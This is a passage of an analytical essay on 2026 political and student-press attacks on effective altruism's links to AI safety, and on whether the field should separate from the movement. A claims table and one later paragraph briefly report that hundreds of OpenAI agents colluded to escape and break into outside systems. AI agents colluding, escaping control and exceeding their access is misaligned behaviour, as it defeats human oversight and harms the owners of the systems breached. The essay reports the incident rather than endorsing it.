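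The ties also don't show that the warnings are false. An Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, complains that critics "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". The same standard applies to Sacks. His firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. This is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

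Sacks proposes that professional auditors, rather than nonprofits, oversee AI companies. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report, says that Anthropic announced it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consultancy Accenture soon after he criticised METR's closeness to the company. Outside evaluation is useful, but an auditor that wants the company's next contract also has a conflict of interest.

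### Two student publications

In autumn 2026 two conservative student publications brought the criticism to campus. The Stanford Review alleged "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. The Harvard Salient accused national organisations of turning Harvard into "an ideological conversion institute". Both name people and organisations, and some of their claims can be compared with other records or the replies of the people they accuse.

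| Claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Stanford Review: over 1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to escape and get into outside systems | METR's investigators found about 1,200 communicating and about 700 joining the attack |
| Stanford Review: the investigators are embedded in the EA network | Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt's employer has received more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving |
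| Stanford Review: Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute | The MisAnthropic Statement lists Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, as its founder and chair |
| Harvard Salient: in practice, EA usually means paying to prevent world-ending events | The EA Forum's figures put existential risk and longtermism at 34.3 per cent of EA funding in 2022 |
| Harvard Salient: paid adults run clubs that students supposedly run | One manager says students choose their own officers and programme; another says staff arrange speakers and social events |
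| Harvard Salient: the groups help only students who proclaim "absolute fidelity" | Steven Pinker, a faculty adviser to the Harvard group, knew of no ideological test for its fellowships |

The Stanford Review's best evidence of planning concerns Coxon. It reports that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation, and that his account was less than a week old. This suggests that he prepared his announcement with a journalist, as people who resign in public often do. It doesn't show that anyone else planned the announcement, let alone that anyone planned the July break-in, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. The rest of the case relies largely on careers, grants, friendships and the order of events. An incident that serious would probably have led to a bill, an open letter and an investigation anyway. The Review acknowledges that the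 proposals might reduce existential risk.

The Review mentions universities mostly as places where its subjects met the movement. METR's chief executive founded an effective altruism society at Exeter, and Cotra co-founded one at Berkeley. Donors have said openly that they fund student groups to lead members into this kind of work, so the Review is describing a programme that works as its funders intended.

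The Harvard Salient says that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to attend classes and pose as undergraduates. The job listing it quotes is for people who can "build rapport" with students and choose the framings that will attract them, which isn't the same as posing as students. Sarah Bluhm, co-president of the Network for EA Support and Training, which advises the Harvard group, told the Salient that attending classes was not part of any role there. Her co-president, Matt Reardon, said it wasn't central to the job but he didn't oppose it if the organisers were welcome.

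The Salient calls these answers "double-speak", but they're compatible, since an employer can permit something without requiring it. Reardon's answer does support a smaller complaint. He says the network's staff may meet interested students one to one to recommend reading, and those students ought to know that the staff member is paid to be there.

The claim about "absolute fidelity" is the least plausible, because in 2024 the movement's leading figures said they wanted AI safety work to include many people with no interest in effective altruism.

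### What has happened to academics

Reporters have documented consequences mainly for nonprofits and companies. World Journal describes Trump's allies sidelining safety advocates while adopting some of their proposals, and Trump put both Sacks and Michael on his new "Super Intelligence Force". Scribner's report for Axios and AFP's two articles on the movement mention no academic who has lost a grant, a job or a visa because of a tie to it. This is only weak evidence that no academic has, because the reporters focused mostly on the movement and the companies, and rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason.

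Political attacks on effective altruism could affect federal research funding. In 2023 the National Science Foundation ran a safety programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy, and an administration that attacks the movement by name may not want to repeat the arrangement.

Some professors still discuss effective altruism under their own names. The Standard quotes Brian Berkey of the University of Pennsylvania and Theodore Lechterman of IE University in Madrid, as well as Richard Chappell, who defends the movement. But studying such ideas is part of a philosopher's job. A computer scientist who needs both federal grants and Coefficient Giving's money has more to lose by speaking, and news stories wouldn't report it if she stayed silent.

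Pinker, a psychologist, is the clearest example of an academic setting limits on his association with effective altruism. He told the Salient that he would step down as adviser if he thought the Harvard group cared more about "'long-termism' and AI doomerism" than about effective philanthropy. He accepts the label as long as it means charity, whereas many safety researchers keep the concern about AI and drop the label. Pinker also signed the MisAnthropic Statement, so signing it doesn't show that a professor fears extinction.

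### Whether AI safety should leave the movement

Effective altruists were debating their connection to AI safety well before politicians took an interest. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, argued that the field's growth had changed its relationship with the community since about 2022. He asked whether the community should keep enlarging the field or become distinct from it, and called his thoughts "rough speculation".

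One reason to separate AI safety research from effective altruism is that safety methods are useful only if developers adopt them, and developers will adopt them more readily if they don't seem to belong to one movement. An engineer who doesn't share the movement's concern for animals or the distant future can still want AI systems that don't lie. Separation might also protect independent thinking, because an effective altruism group that isn't meant to produce safety researchers doesn't have to see it as a failure when a member decides against AI safety. The FTX fraud also showed that one donor's crime could embarrass every scientist connected with the movement.

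*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It criticizes them for keeping one of the movement's conclusions while losing interest in comparing causes and in the moral concern that led them to it. That loss of interest would matter even to someone who cares only about results, because as the field grows, somebody has to keep asking whether the next researcher would do more good working on another cause.

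Separating AI safety from effective altruism could also make thinking less independent. A student who worries about AI has to defend her priorities at an effective altruism meeting, where others work on malaria or chicken welfare, but not in a group devoted to AI safety, where everyone already agrees that the subject matters.

The movement's leading figures seem to have preferred a partial separation. In *Update on cause area focus working group*, three respondents thought the Centre for Effective Altruism should run only cause-specific conferences. But all the respondents disagreed that effective altruists should "taboo" the movement's name, giving answers from 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 (very strong disagreement) to 10 (very strong agreement).

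The attacks of 2026 are some evidence that distance from the label does little to protect people whose history is easy to look up. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism", but the memo still put her in the "knot". METR is a separate organisation with its own name, but critics still found its chief executive's old student society. Distance can also make an ordinary past look like a secret. A professor who says that she took a course run by effective altruists, that Coefficient Giving pays for two of her students, and that her data are public leaves critics with much less to reveal.

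The only problem for a professor with no such history is that other people assume a connection to effective altruism. A field with a separate identity would help her, and to some extent she already has one, because a computer science department asks its doctoral students for publishable research and doesn't require them to join anything.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in a November 2026 article published in Khaleej Times that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up rather than retreat. He thought the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He said that AI safety got the most emphasis, but that it would be false to say effective altruism is AI safety, and that global health had received much more money for many years.

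Robinson is right about the past, but 2026 may be different. Coefficient Giving expects to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety this year, about half of the $2 billion that Semafor expects it to give away in total. GiveWell also expects to grant more than $1 billion, so Coefficient Giving alone may now spend roughly as much on AI as GiveWell does on health. If the money keeps moving towards AI, Robinson will find it harder to persuade people that the two are separate.

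Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who credits effective altruism's pioneers with getting AI risk taken seriously, was sceptical when they took up the cause. He told AFP that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" but had been "totally wrong", and he now shares their concern. AFP met him at an effective altruism conference, so he is hardly an example of an academic who reached that concern independently of the movement. Yoshua Bengio is a better example, since ChatGPT changed his mind and he never joined the movement.
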